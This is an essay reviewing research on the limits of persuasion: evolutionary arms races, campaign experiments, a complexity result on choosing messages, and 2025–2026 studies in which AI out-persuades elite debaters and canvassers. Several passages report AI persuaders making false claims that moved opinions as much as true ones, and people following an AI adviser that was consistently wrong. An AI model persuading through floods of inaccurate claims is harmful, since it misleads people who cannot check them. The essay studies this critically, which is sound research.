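Predators can fail half the time even though speed helps them a lot, because their prey have evolved to be fast too. Human persuaders may often fail for a similar reason. We would expect them to have only modest success if listeners had become better at resisting persuasion as persuaders became more skilled, so that success doesn't tell us how well a persuader would do against listeners who had not.

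Resistance is unlikely to become perfect, because mild manipulation does the target little harm. *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002) uses a game in which one animal tries to get another to make an effort $x$. The persuader gains $x$ and the target gains $x - x^2$. The target does best at $x = 0.5$, where it gains 0.25.

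A persuader who gets the target to make an effort of 0.6 gains 20% more, while the target loses only 4%. At an effort of 0.9, the persuader would gain 80% more, but the target would lose 64%. So selection acts weakly against small manipulations and strongly against large ones. If people evolved under similar pressures, they should be fairly easy to nudge but much harder to talk into ruining themselves.

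### Would these defences work against a machine?

Enquist and colleagues also simulated persuaders that could try different signals. With only one signal available, targets settled on the effort that was best for them. With two or more, the signals kept changing and targets on average put in more effort than was good for them. This effort increased with the number of signals persuaders could choose from. Targets could not evolve a defence against a signal that nobody was using yet.

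In another simulation, the researchers stopped the targets from evolving while the persuaders continued, and manipulation increased. When they stopped the persuaders from evolving instead, the targets returned to their best response. In 1996, William Rice did something similar with live fruit flies, letting males evolve for 30 to 40 generations while females could not evolve in response. The males got better at mating with females that had already mated, and females kept with them died at a higher rate.

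Human genes are effectively frozen by comparison with AI systems, which developers replace every few months. Our ancestors also never met a talking machine. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, proposed that prey often stay ahead of predators because a rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner. McLean and colleagues show that a predator's rarity can easily outweigh this. In their model, the strength of selection on prey to escape is

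$$S = \frac{aN_y}{\mu N_x + apN_y},$$

where $N_y$ predators each attack $a$ times per unit of time, a fraction $p$ of attacks succeed, and $N_x$ prey die of other causes at a rate $\mu$. If $a = 1$ and both $p$ and $\mu$ are 0.5, selection is about fifty times weaker with one predator per hundred prey than with equal numbers. With no predators, it is zero.

Everyone tries to persuade others, so people evolved among persuaders. Those persuaders were all human, though, and some of the signs people use to judge them would be misleading about a machine. If a stranger writes you a careful 600-word answer, the effort suggests that they take your question seriously, but an AI system can write 600 words to everyone at almost no cost. People also form an impression of a stranger's trustworthiness within a tenth of a second of seeing their face, and a designer can give a computer-generated speaker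 any face.

Checks on the message itself should be more reliable, because a claim that contradicts what you know is suspicious whoever makes it. But a persuader who knows your beliefs can avoid such claims. Checking also takes knowledge and time, and an AI system can state facts faster than anyone can check them. Most importantly, people are supposed to accept good arguments, so if an AI system knows more of them than any human speaker, it could persuade many people even when their defences are working normally.

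People can also fall for things they have little reason to guard against. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* discusses shoppers who choose between nearly identical brands because of an advert or a position on a shelf. These shoppers aren't gullible, because it hardly matters which brand they buy. The review objects that responding to minor cues still creates opportunities for manipulation. A persuader who could influence thousands of seemingly trivial choices might have a large effect without making people suspicious.

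People can learn new defences much faster than they can evolve them. One of the first banner adverts on the web, in 1994, reportedly got clicks from 44% of the people who saw it, whereas well under 1% is now normal. Enquist and colleagues predict this kind of decline as consumers adapt, although some of the early clicks must have been curiosity. People might become wary of AI persuaders in the same way, but an AI system can change its approach much more quickly than an advertiser could in 1994. People can also refuse to talk to an AI persuader, in which case its skill makes no difference.

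### How far do campaigns move people?

Political campaigns provide some of the best evidence on how much persuasion achieves, because researchers can randomly choose who receives a message. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, nine of them their own. Their best estimate was that adverts and personal contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections.

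They found that campaigns did have some effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify voters who might change their minds. Contact long before election day also changed people's choices at first, but the effect faded. Persuasion worked better in primaries and in votes on specific proposals, where voters can't simply follow their party.

Adverts also have small effects in surveys. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 adverts, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, on 34,000 people. On average, an advert changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Its effect on how people intended to vote was less than one percentage point and not statistically significant.

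Larger effects are often short-lived. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let researchers decide at random where and when to air about $2 million of advertising. The heaviest week of television adverts raised support for Perry by about five percentage points, but the gain disappeared within a week or two. In 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for up to seven hours a week. After a month, the viewers' opinions had shifted on several subjects. Two months later, most had gone back to Fox and the changes had largely disappeared.

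Some conversations have had more lasting effects. In a Miami experiment published in 2016, canvassers spent about ten minutes talking with voters about prejudice against transgender people and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Voters' feelings towards transgender people improved by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale, and the improvement lasted at least three months.

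Broockman and Kalla followed this with three larger experiments, published in 2020. Arguments alone had no detectable effect on attitudes to immigrants. When canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories without judging each other, the conversations had an effect that lasted at least four months. The effect was only 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile.

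These results support Mercier's view that mass persuasion is difficult. They are weaker evidence of a low task ceiling, because campaigns are often bad at choosing what to say. In 2024 Broockman, Kalla and colleagues asked more than 1,500 political professionals to predict which of 172 messages would work best. The professionals did barely better than chance and about as well as the general public. GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments were considerably more useful than the professionals' predictions.

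Campaigns can also test their adverts, which seems to help. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 adverts that American campaigns had tested on over 500,000 people. Some adverts were meaningfully more persuasive than others, but common theories of what makes a good advert were poor at predicting which. A persuader who knew which adverts would work could therefore beat the average campaign, though the differences between adverts were small.

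Most of this research is about one-way messages on subjects where people have already taken sides. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI won over nearly half of its opponents in conversation. The participants had agreed to discuss policy and answered questions straight afterwards, so this result isn't comparable with an election result. But it does suggest that a persuader can achieve more in a conversation than the zero effect on votes for president implies.

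### Predicting people's lives

People's unpredictability might also limit a persuader. The Fragile Families Challenge, organised by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, is one of the best tests of this. It used a study of more than 4,000 families with children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers received nearly 13,000 variables collected between each child's birth and age nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the family had trouble paying for basic needs.

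In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions. The organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had kept secret, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2},$$

where $y$ is the true outcome, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome among the families the teams could see. Perfect predictions would score 1, and giving every family the average would score 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for trouble paying for basic needs, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, since $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$. Simple models with four variables did almost as well as the winners.

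Cleverer methods weren't much use with these data. More families or different questions might have improved the predictions, but events between the ages of nine and 15 must also have mattered, and nobody could have known about those in advance. A scheme that depended on predicting what someone would do in six years would face the same difficulty, however intelligent the schemer was.

In a live conversation, the persuader gets feedback, so it doesn't need to predict in advance which of eight possible worries is putting someone off. Three yes-or-no questions can identify the worry if the person answers honestly, because $2^3 = 8$. The persuader only has to predict the person's reaction to its next remark, and it can try something else if that prediction is wrong.

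Feedback helps less with making a change of opinion last, because whether someone still agrees three months later depends partly on what they read and whom they talk to in the meantime.

### Searching for the right message

A persuader who knew exactly how a listener would react to every message would still have to find the best one. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) analyses this search as a problem in computer science. A persuader has a list of facts and wants to know whether revealing some of them would raise the listener's belief in a claim above a chosen level.

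Suppose ten people are equally likely to have stolen a painting, and four of them work at the museum. A lawyer wants to convince a jury that an employee did it.

| What the lawyer reveals | Employees still suspected | Visitors still suspected | Chance it was an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| The thief is left-handed | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| The thief wore a red coat | 1 | 3 | 25% |
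| Both facts | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Either fact alone weakens the case, but together they prove it, because the only left-handed person in a red coat is an employee. A lawyer who tested the facts one at a time would reject both. The jury's job is much easier than the lawyer's, because once it has heard both facts, it only has to check who fits both.

Wojtowicz's theorem is that this problem is *NP-complete*, which means that it is both in *NP* and *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick way of solving it would give a quick way of solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems can't be solved quickly, but the theorem doesn't depend on that.

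The published proof has a gap. It translates a known NP-complete problem, exact cover, into a persuasion problem. Exact cover asks for a selection of sets that together contain every item exactly once, so no item can be in two of the chosen sets. The translation only ensures that no item is in *all* of them. With the items 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, the persuasion problem has a solution but exact cover has none.

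The theorem is still true, because a similar problem, set cover, can take its place. Set cover asks whether a limited number of sets can include every item. Let each item be an unfavourable possibility that would ruin the persuader's case, and let each fact rule out the items in one set along with one favourable possibility. The persuader then has to rule out every item with as few facts as possible, which is set cover. (One minor unfavourable possibility has to remain whatever the persuader says, or losing favourable ones would do no harm.)

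With 30 facts there are about a billion combinations, and a persuader who could test a million a second would test them all in 18 minutes. With 50 facts it would take 36 years. A persuader a thousand times faster would need only 13 days for 50 facts, but 36 years for 60. So a faster persuader can find messages that a slower one would miss, but if it has to test every combination, being a thousand times faster lets it handle only ten more facts in the same time.

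Many real cases are much easier than this. If a company wants its product to look good and has a hundred independent test results, it can publish the best ones. A persuader can also use experience to guess which facts will work together instead of trying every combination. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so we can't infer from it how hard it is to find a good message for a particular person.

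The theorem is about how long it takes to find the best message, so it also doesn't set a ceiling on how much that message can persuade. In the museum example, the best message makes the jury certain, but with different facts it might change nothing.

Wojtowicz's model also assumes that listeners take the facts at face value. A more vigilant jury would ask why the lawyer chose those two facts and what the other side had to say. The best message for a trusting listener may fail with such a jury, and the persuader would have to search for one that works even on listeners who know the persuader is selecting the evidence.

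## Do AI systems persuade better than skilled people?

If an AI system changes more minds than the best human persuaders under the same conditions, those people can't have been at the task ceiling. Researchers have compared AI and human persuasion for several years, and until recently AI did no better than people on average.

### From Project Debater to GPT-4

In 2019, IBM's AI debating system, Project Debater, argued for preschool subsidies in a live debate with Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, an essay by a former competitive debater, reports that audience support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% during the debate, while opposition rose from 13% to 30%. Yet 58% of the audience thought the AI had provided the more enriching content, against 20% for Natarajan. He won with fewer facts, whereas researchers running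 later experiments attributed AI's success largely to facts.

General-purpose models did better, though mostly against weaker opposition. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short online debates with another participant or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal data about its opponent, it was the more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs that didn't tie. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates, won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth out of 21. Raters decided who won, so this result measures how well the debaters seemed to argue, not whether anyone changed their mind.

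*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no statistically significant difference between AI and human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which would put the average participant who heard from an AI at about the 51st percentile of those who heard from a human.

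This is a fair summary of the older systems but weak evidence about current ones. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. The results also varied much more than chance would explain, so the average probably combines situations where AI did better with situations where people did.

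### Size and training

Many AI abilities improve as developers build larger models. To see whether persuasion does, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, showed 25,982 Americans short political messages written by 24 models or by human researchers. The effect on opinions rose by 1.26 percentage points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count (the number of values it adjusts in training). So each doubling in size added

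$$1.26 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.87 \text{ points.}$$

Increasing a model's size from one billion parameters to two billion improved its persuasiveness as much as increasing it from 100 billion to 200 billion. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

Small models seemed to persuade poorly mainly because they wrote incoherently or went off topic. Once the researchers accounted for this, model size no longer had a detectable effect. The largest models already wrote coherently and stayed on topic every time, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to reach a ceiling soon.

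AI systems had more room to become more persuasive in conversation than in single written messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more so.

Later training made more difference than size, though size still mattered. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of 1.59 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.50 points. To gain 3.50 points from size alone, a developer would need about $10^{3.50/1.59} \approx 160$ times the computing power.

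The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as large as the older GPT-4o's. Models that companies had already trained heavily gained only 0.63 points.

Studies differ on which kind of training works. In the same study, training models to imitate successful conversations brought no clear gain. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) that training on persuasive writing made a model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, one of which had changed readers' opinions more than the other, added almost nothing. They used a small model that wrote single texts, so the two results may not conflict.

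A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Information about the listener added only 0.43 points. Models told to use deep canvassing, the non-judgmental exchange of stories that worked for human canvassers, were less persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible. This may be partly because an AI system has no experiences of its own to exchange.

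### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

None of this showed how AI would do against highly skilled persuaders with strong incentives to succeed. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and an audience of 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. A website then matched them with a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which. The two exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes, and then the participant rated the position again. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to use facts. AI companies have since released stronger models.

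The table shows how each group of human persuaders prepared and how far they moved opinions, in points compared with the comparison group.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay per hour | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
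| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 16 hours' paid preparation and 7 hours' practice in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds at the same task. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half had held at least 10,000 such conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, so they could choose the ones they expected to argue best.

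Ordinary people got a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth. Everyone else competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how close they came to matching AI. These bonuses averaged £8 to £10.

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's mind, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

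After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. AI's lead fell more than the table shows, because the 4.6 figure compares the debaters with AI's average over three experiments. Measured within each experiment, the lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. About half of that fall was because AI did slightly worse the second time.

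There was little sign that the averages hid a few brilliant persuaders. The best human persuader, one of the coached debaters, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI's. These estimates were adjusted towards the average for each person's group, so they could understate how good an exceptional persuader was. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were above AI's at the usual threshold for significance. If all the persuaders had been exactly as good as AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such estimates.

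AI also led on all ten policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger with people who initially disagreed, though people who already agreed had less room to move.

### Raising money

People can change their rating on a scale without changing their behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

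Participants who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something else, while those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

This is an impressive result, but the canvassers were at a disadvantage because they had to type, and much of their experience was presumably in speech. Hackenburg and colleagues also used the model that had done best so far and told it to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked in an earlier study. And giving away £1 from a bonus is a much smaller request than the monthly payment from a person's own bank account that fundraisers often want.

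### Why did AI win?

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI in one group wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusted its instructions daily until its messages were about as long as the debaters'.

| | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
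|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters were almost equally persuasive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 1.6 points, so neither can have been much more persuasive than the other. AI's advantage therefore depended on how much it could write in the time available.

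The researchers think the number of factual claims the AI could fit in mattered most. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their persuasive effects. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower for making them feel understood.

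The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effects less well, accounting for 75% of the variation, which suggests that false claims helped about as much as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

The earlier experiments fit this account. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Models also seem to argue this way without being asked. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found appeals to logic in 69% of AI replies to everyday questions, compared with 23% of popular human replies on Reddit. People relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony. The study didn't measure which replies changed anyone's mind.

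But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the debaters made about 3 claims per conversation before coaching and 4.6 after it. The restricted AI made 12 and did no better, even though its conversations were also longer, averaging 6.4 exchanges compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones or explained them better.

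The effect of making more claims is also hard to separate from the effects of everything else that comes with longer messages, because the experimenters randomly assigned the restriction on length and speed but not the number of claims. They suggest three ways more claims could help. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to this listener. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without thinking much about what is on it.

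These explanations have different implications for a more intelligent persuader. If most people are moved by one argument out of 37, a persuader who understood them well enough could make only that argument and do just as well at human speed. Personal information improved persuasion only slightly in the 2025 study, which is evidence against this, but that information was mostly about people's backgrounds and opinions, which may not be enough to find the right argument.

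### How much room is left?

AI did better than the debaters with the same audience, so the debaters were below the task ceiling for this kind of conversation. The AI's 13 or 14 points is the best result so far, but the ceiling could be much higher.

The AI probably couldn't become much more persuasive just by writing more. It wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation (294 words per message over 6.5 exchanges). At a fairly normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, that takes eight minutes to read, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Even if participants had spent all that time reading, they could have read less than twice as many words.

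A rough calculation shows what that might achieve. Going from 12 claims to 37 raised the effect by 4.2 points, which comes to

$$\frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)} \approx 2.6$$

points for each doubling. Filling the whole 14 minutes would therefore add about two points, if the same pattern continued and people didn't get bored. To do much better, a persuader would have to make better use of the same number of words.

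The tie at human speed is the best evidence on whether that is possible, but it could mean two things. Skilled people may already choose their words about as well as anyone could, so that AI can equal them but not beat them. Or these particular models may be no better at choosing words than a good debater.

The researchers could detect no variation in persuasiveness among the debaters. This gives the first interpretation some support, since we would expect little variation if they were all close to a limit. But each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, and opinions are noisy, so the researchers could easily have missed real differences.

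Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study provides evidence for the second interpretation. In the study's last experiment, having a model choose the best of 20 candidate replies raised the effect by 0.80 points but added only 0.32 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.1 points of the gain. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from better replies, which means the models' usual wording was not as persuasive as it could have been. But those were older models, and showing that they could improve doesn't show that the best debaters could.

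The restricted AI was also at a disadvantage because it had been told to be brief but not trained to persuade in 50 words, whereas the debaters had hours of practice at their natural length. A model trained to write short messages might well beat them. The second interpretation therefore looks more likely, but only an experiment with such a model could settle the question.

### Typing speed is not brain size

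The experiments show that a bodily limit held the debaters back. They wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, including the time to read the last message and think. Typing accounts for some of the delay and recall for some of it. The restricted AI made one claim every 29 words, while the coached debaters made one every 60, so they would probably have made fewer claims than the AI even if they could have typed as fast as they liked.

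The gap measured in these experiments is not evidence that energy limits human persuasion, because the experiments didn't vary the debaters' brain size or energy use. A bigger brain might recall more facts, but it wouldn't make anyone type faster. The gap comes from a task that didn't exist when human brains evolved, so our ancestors faced no selection for typing speed.

Part of the AI's advantage may even come from the website. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. Without these restrictions, a campaigner with a file of prepared paragraphs could send 300 words in a few seconds. The prepared paragraphs would fit the conversation less well than a fresh reply, but the AI's advantage might be smaller than 4 points.

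The former debater notes in the essay that AI won when both sides had equal time, but not when they had equal speed and length. Speed is relevant to whether AI is superhuman, but the comparison with equal speed and length is a better test of whether people are good at choosing what to say.

### How long does the effect last?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, and found that most of the change in opinions had disappeared.

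| | Straight afterwards | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, but this difference isn't good evidence that AI's effect lasts better. If 14% of the human persuaders' effect had also remained, it would have been about 1.0, well inside the interval. The survey does show that some of AI's effect was real, because people who had only been trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to still report a changed view months later.

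The decline seems to be fast at first and then much slower. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking at that rate, about 0.01% of it would have been left after ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, so we can't combine their results into one curve, but a small part of the change apparently lasts.

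About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the participants got another £1 and another chance to give some of it away. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

After ten months, then, AI's measured lead over people is only 1.5 points. That could mean the task ceiling for lasting persuasion is low, because so much else happens to people in that time. But each conversation took only 15 minutes, and neither side was aiming for a lasting effect. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same case many times. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would have a larger effect or whether people would stop listening.

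### Who was missing?

The researchers paid volunteers to have these conversations, and many took part more than once. AI was still ahead in participants' first sessions, and in 45 of the 49 groups the researchers checked, such as different ages and political leanings. But people who would never sign up for a political conversation might respond differently. Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, reviewed the study in his newsletter, *Reasonable People*, in June 2026. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes him doubting that most of us give opposing views 14 minutes of sincere attention in daily life.

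The human persuaders were also strangers to their audience. AI may not persuade better than a friend or family doctor, whom the audience already trusts.

Spoken conversation could also reduce AI's lead. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so one of the AI's 294-word messages would take about two minutes to say, and a listener couldn't follow it much faster. Speech would remove most of AI's speed advantage and let people use their voices and faces. Faces may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. But people in that research watched political messages and couldn't reply.

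The experiments didn't include experienced salespeople or negotiators, who may be better persuaders than debaters. In the largest test of an AI salesperson, a company tested its own product. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to different versions of each site. On the 20 sites where human staff answered questions by chat, 11.26% of visitors who talked to the company's AI bought something or took a similar step, such as making a booking, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to the staff.

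In sales, AI tied with people even when its speed wasn't limited. One reason may be that a shopper with a simple question, such as whether a sofa will fit, doesn't need many facts. The AI also had to tell customers it was an AI and stick to information in the shop's catalogue, while the AI in the political experiments did neither.

The company had trained its model on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Across all the sites, the model's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than that of GPT-5.2, a leading general-purpose model. If the same ratio held on the 20 sites with staff, GPT-5.2 would have converted about 9.3% of customers, a lower rate than the staff's. Training for the task apparently mattered a lot in sales, as it did in politics.

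Website chat staff are not the best salespeople, so this doesn't show that AI could match the best. Tannenbaum also cites a test with simulated customers in which the strongest of 15 models sold about as well as junior to intermediate salespeople but not as well as experts. The claim that AI outdoes skilled people is therefore well supported for typed arguments about policy and for small donations, but much less so for selling.

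### Is it good news that facts persuade?

Stafford thinks the result reflects well on the audience. People changed their minds because AI gave them more evidence, as reasonable people should, and not because it used a secret technique. He adds that if persuasion needs evidence, reality limits what anyone can be persuaded of.

Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* had made a similar argument about the earlier experiments, that the psychological techniques people worry about, such as tailoring a message to someone's personality, did little compared with relevant facts. He compares AI to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years without convincing everyone of anything they like.

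He is probably right that AI won mostly by giving people reasons, but the reasons didn't have to be true. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. A Llama model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So making false claims, whether deliberately or by mistake, does little to help or hurt a persuader.

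Stafford expects people to stop trusting AI systems that mislead them. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested a similar claim in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again. In some groups the AI adviser always argued for the right answer, and in others always for the wrong one.

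| | Participants followed an AI that was always right | Participants followed an AI that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

When participants found out the correct answers, they soon learned to ignore the bad adviser. Otherwise they followed the bad adviser about as often as the good one, so their epistemic vigilance depended on feedback.

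In another of these experiments, participants followed an AI adviser 83% of the time and a human one 65%. This result, on a different kind of question, agrees with the finding that AI is more persuasive than ordinary people. However, the human advisers were other participants, not experts.

Stafford's prediction therefore seems right for subjects in which people soon discover mistakes, as they do after following bad advice about fixing a tap. But someone who hears 37 claims about immigration policy may never find out which were false.

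## What follows for forecasts of superhuman persuasion?

If evolution has already made people almost as persuasive as anything could be, AI should surpass them at mathematics long before it does at persuasion. By the end of 2026 AI had major results in both fields, so we can check that forecast, though the answer depends on what counts as surpassing people.

### Which came first?

Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments on 16 October 2025, and AI beat elite debaters in the first of them. The most famous mathematical result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.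 By these dates, persuasion came first and the forecast was wrong.

That comparison is unfair because proving the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than moving a stranger's opinion by a few points in 14 minutes. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, is closer to the debaters' task. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. About a tenth of the human contestants also won gold, so AI matched very good young mathematicians but did not beat the best. AI thus reached a high standard on short tests of persuasion and mathematics within a few months of each other.

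A tougher standard is to do what the best people have tried and failed to do for decades. AI met this standard in mathematics in November 2026. In persuasion, the equivalent might be ending a war that generations of diplomats couldn't end, or founding a religion with millions of followers, and no AI system has done either. By this standard the forecast was right about the order, though nobody knows yet how long the gap will be. Success at persuasion would also take longer to confirm. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the Riemann proof the day after its release, but it takes years to see whether a peace agreement holds.

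Even if AI did surpass humans at mathematics before persuasion, evolution may not be the reason. A computer can check a proof, so developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward the right answers. Selection favoured persuasion but not mathematics, and computers can't grade persuasion, so either difference could explain the order.

We can separate the two explanations only with a skill that evolution shaped and computers can score, such as recognising faces. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that the best face-recognition algorithm was about as accurate as the best forensic examiners. That was years before AI could do original mathematics, so a long history of selection doesn't by itself keep AI behind humans. One example isn't conclusive, though, and robots have been slow to learn to handle everyday objects, which evolution also made us good at.

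### Altman's prediction

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. His prediction is compatible with the forecast about mathematics, because AI could surpass people first at mathematics, then at persuasion, and only later at everything else.

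If general intelligence includes social skill, a system that is better than people at everything is also better at persuasion, so Altman could only be wrong that superhuman persuasion will come "well before" superhuman general intelligence. His prediction has held up so far for typed arguments about policy. AI passed the debaters in late 2025, and a year later the best people were still ahead of it at some things. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it does, superhuman persuasion will have come about two years earlier.

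The prediction looks less reliable for persuasion in a broader sense. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, counts diplomacy, politics and religious leadership as persuasion. To be superhuman in this sense, AI would have to persuade substantially better than people like Bill Clinton or the Chinese diplomat Zhou Enlai.

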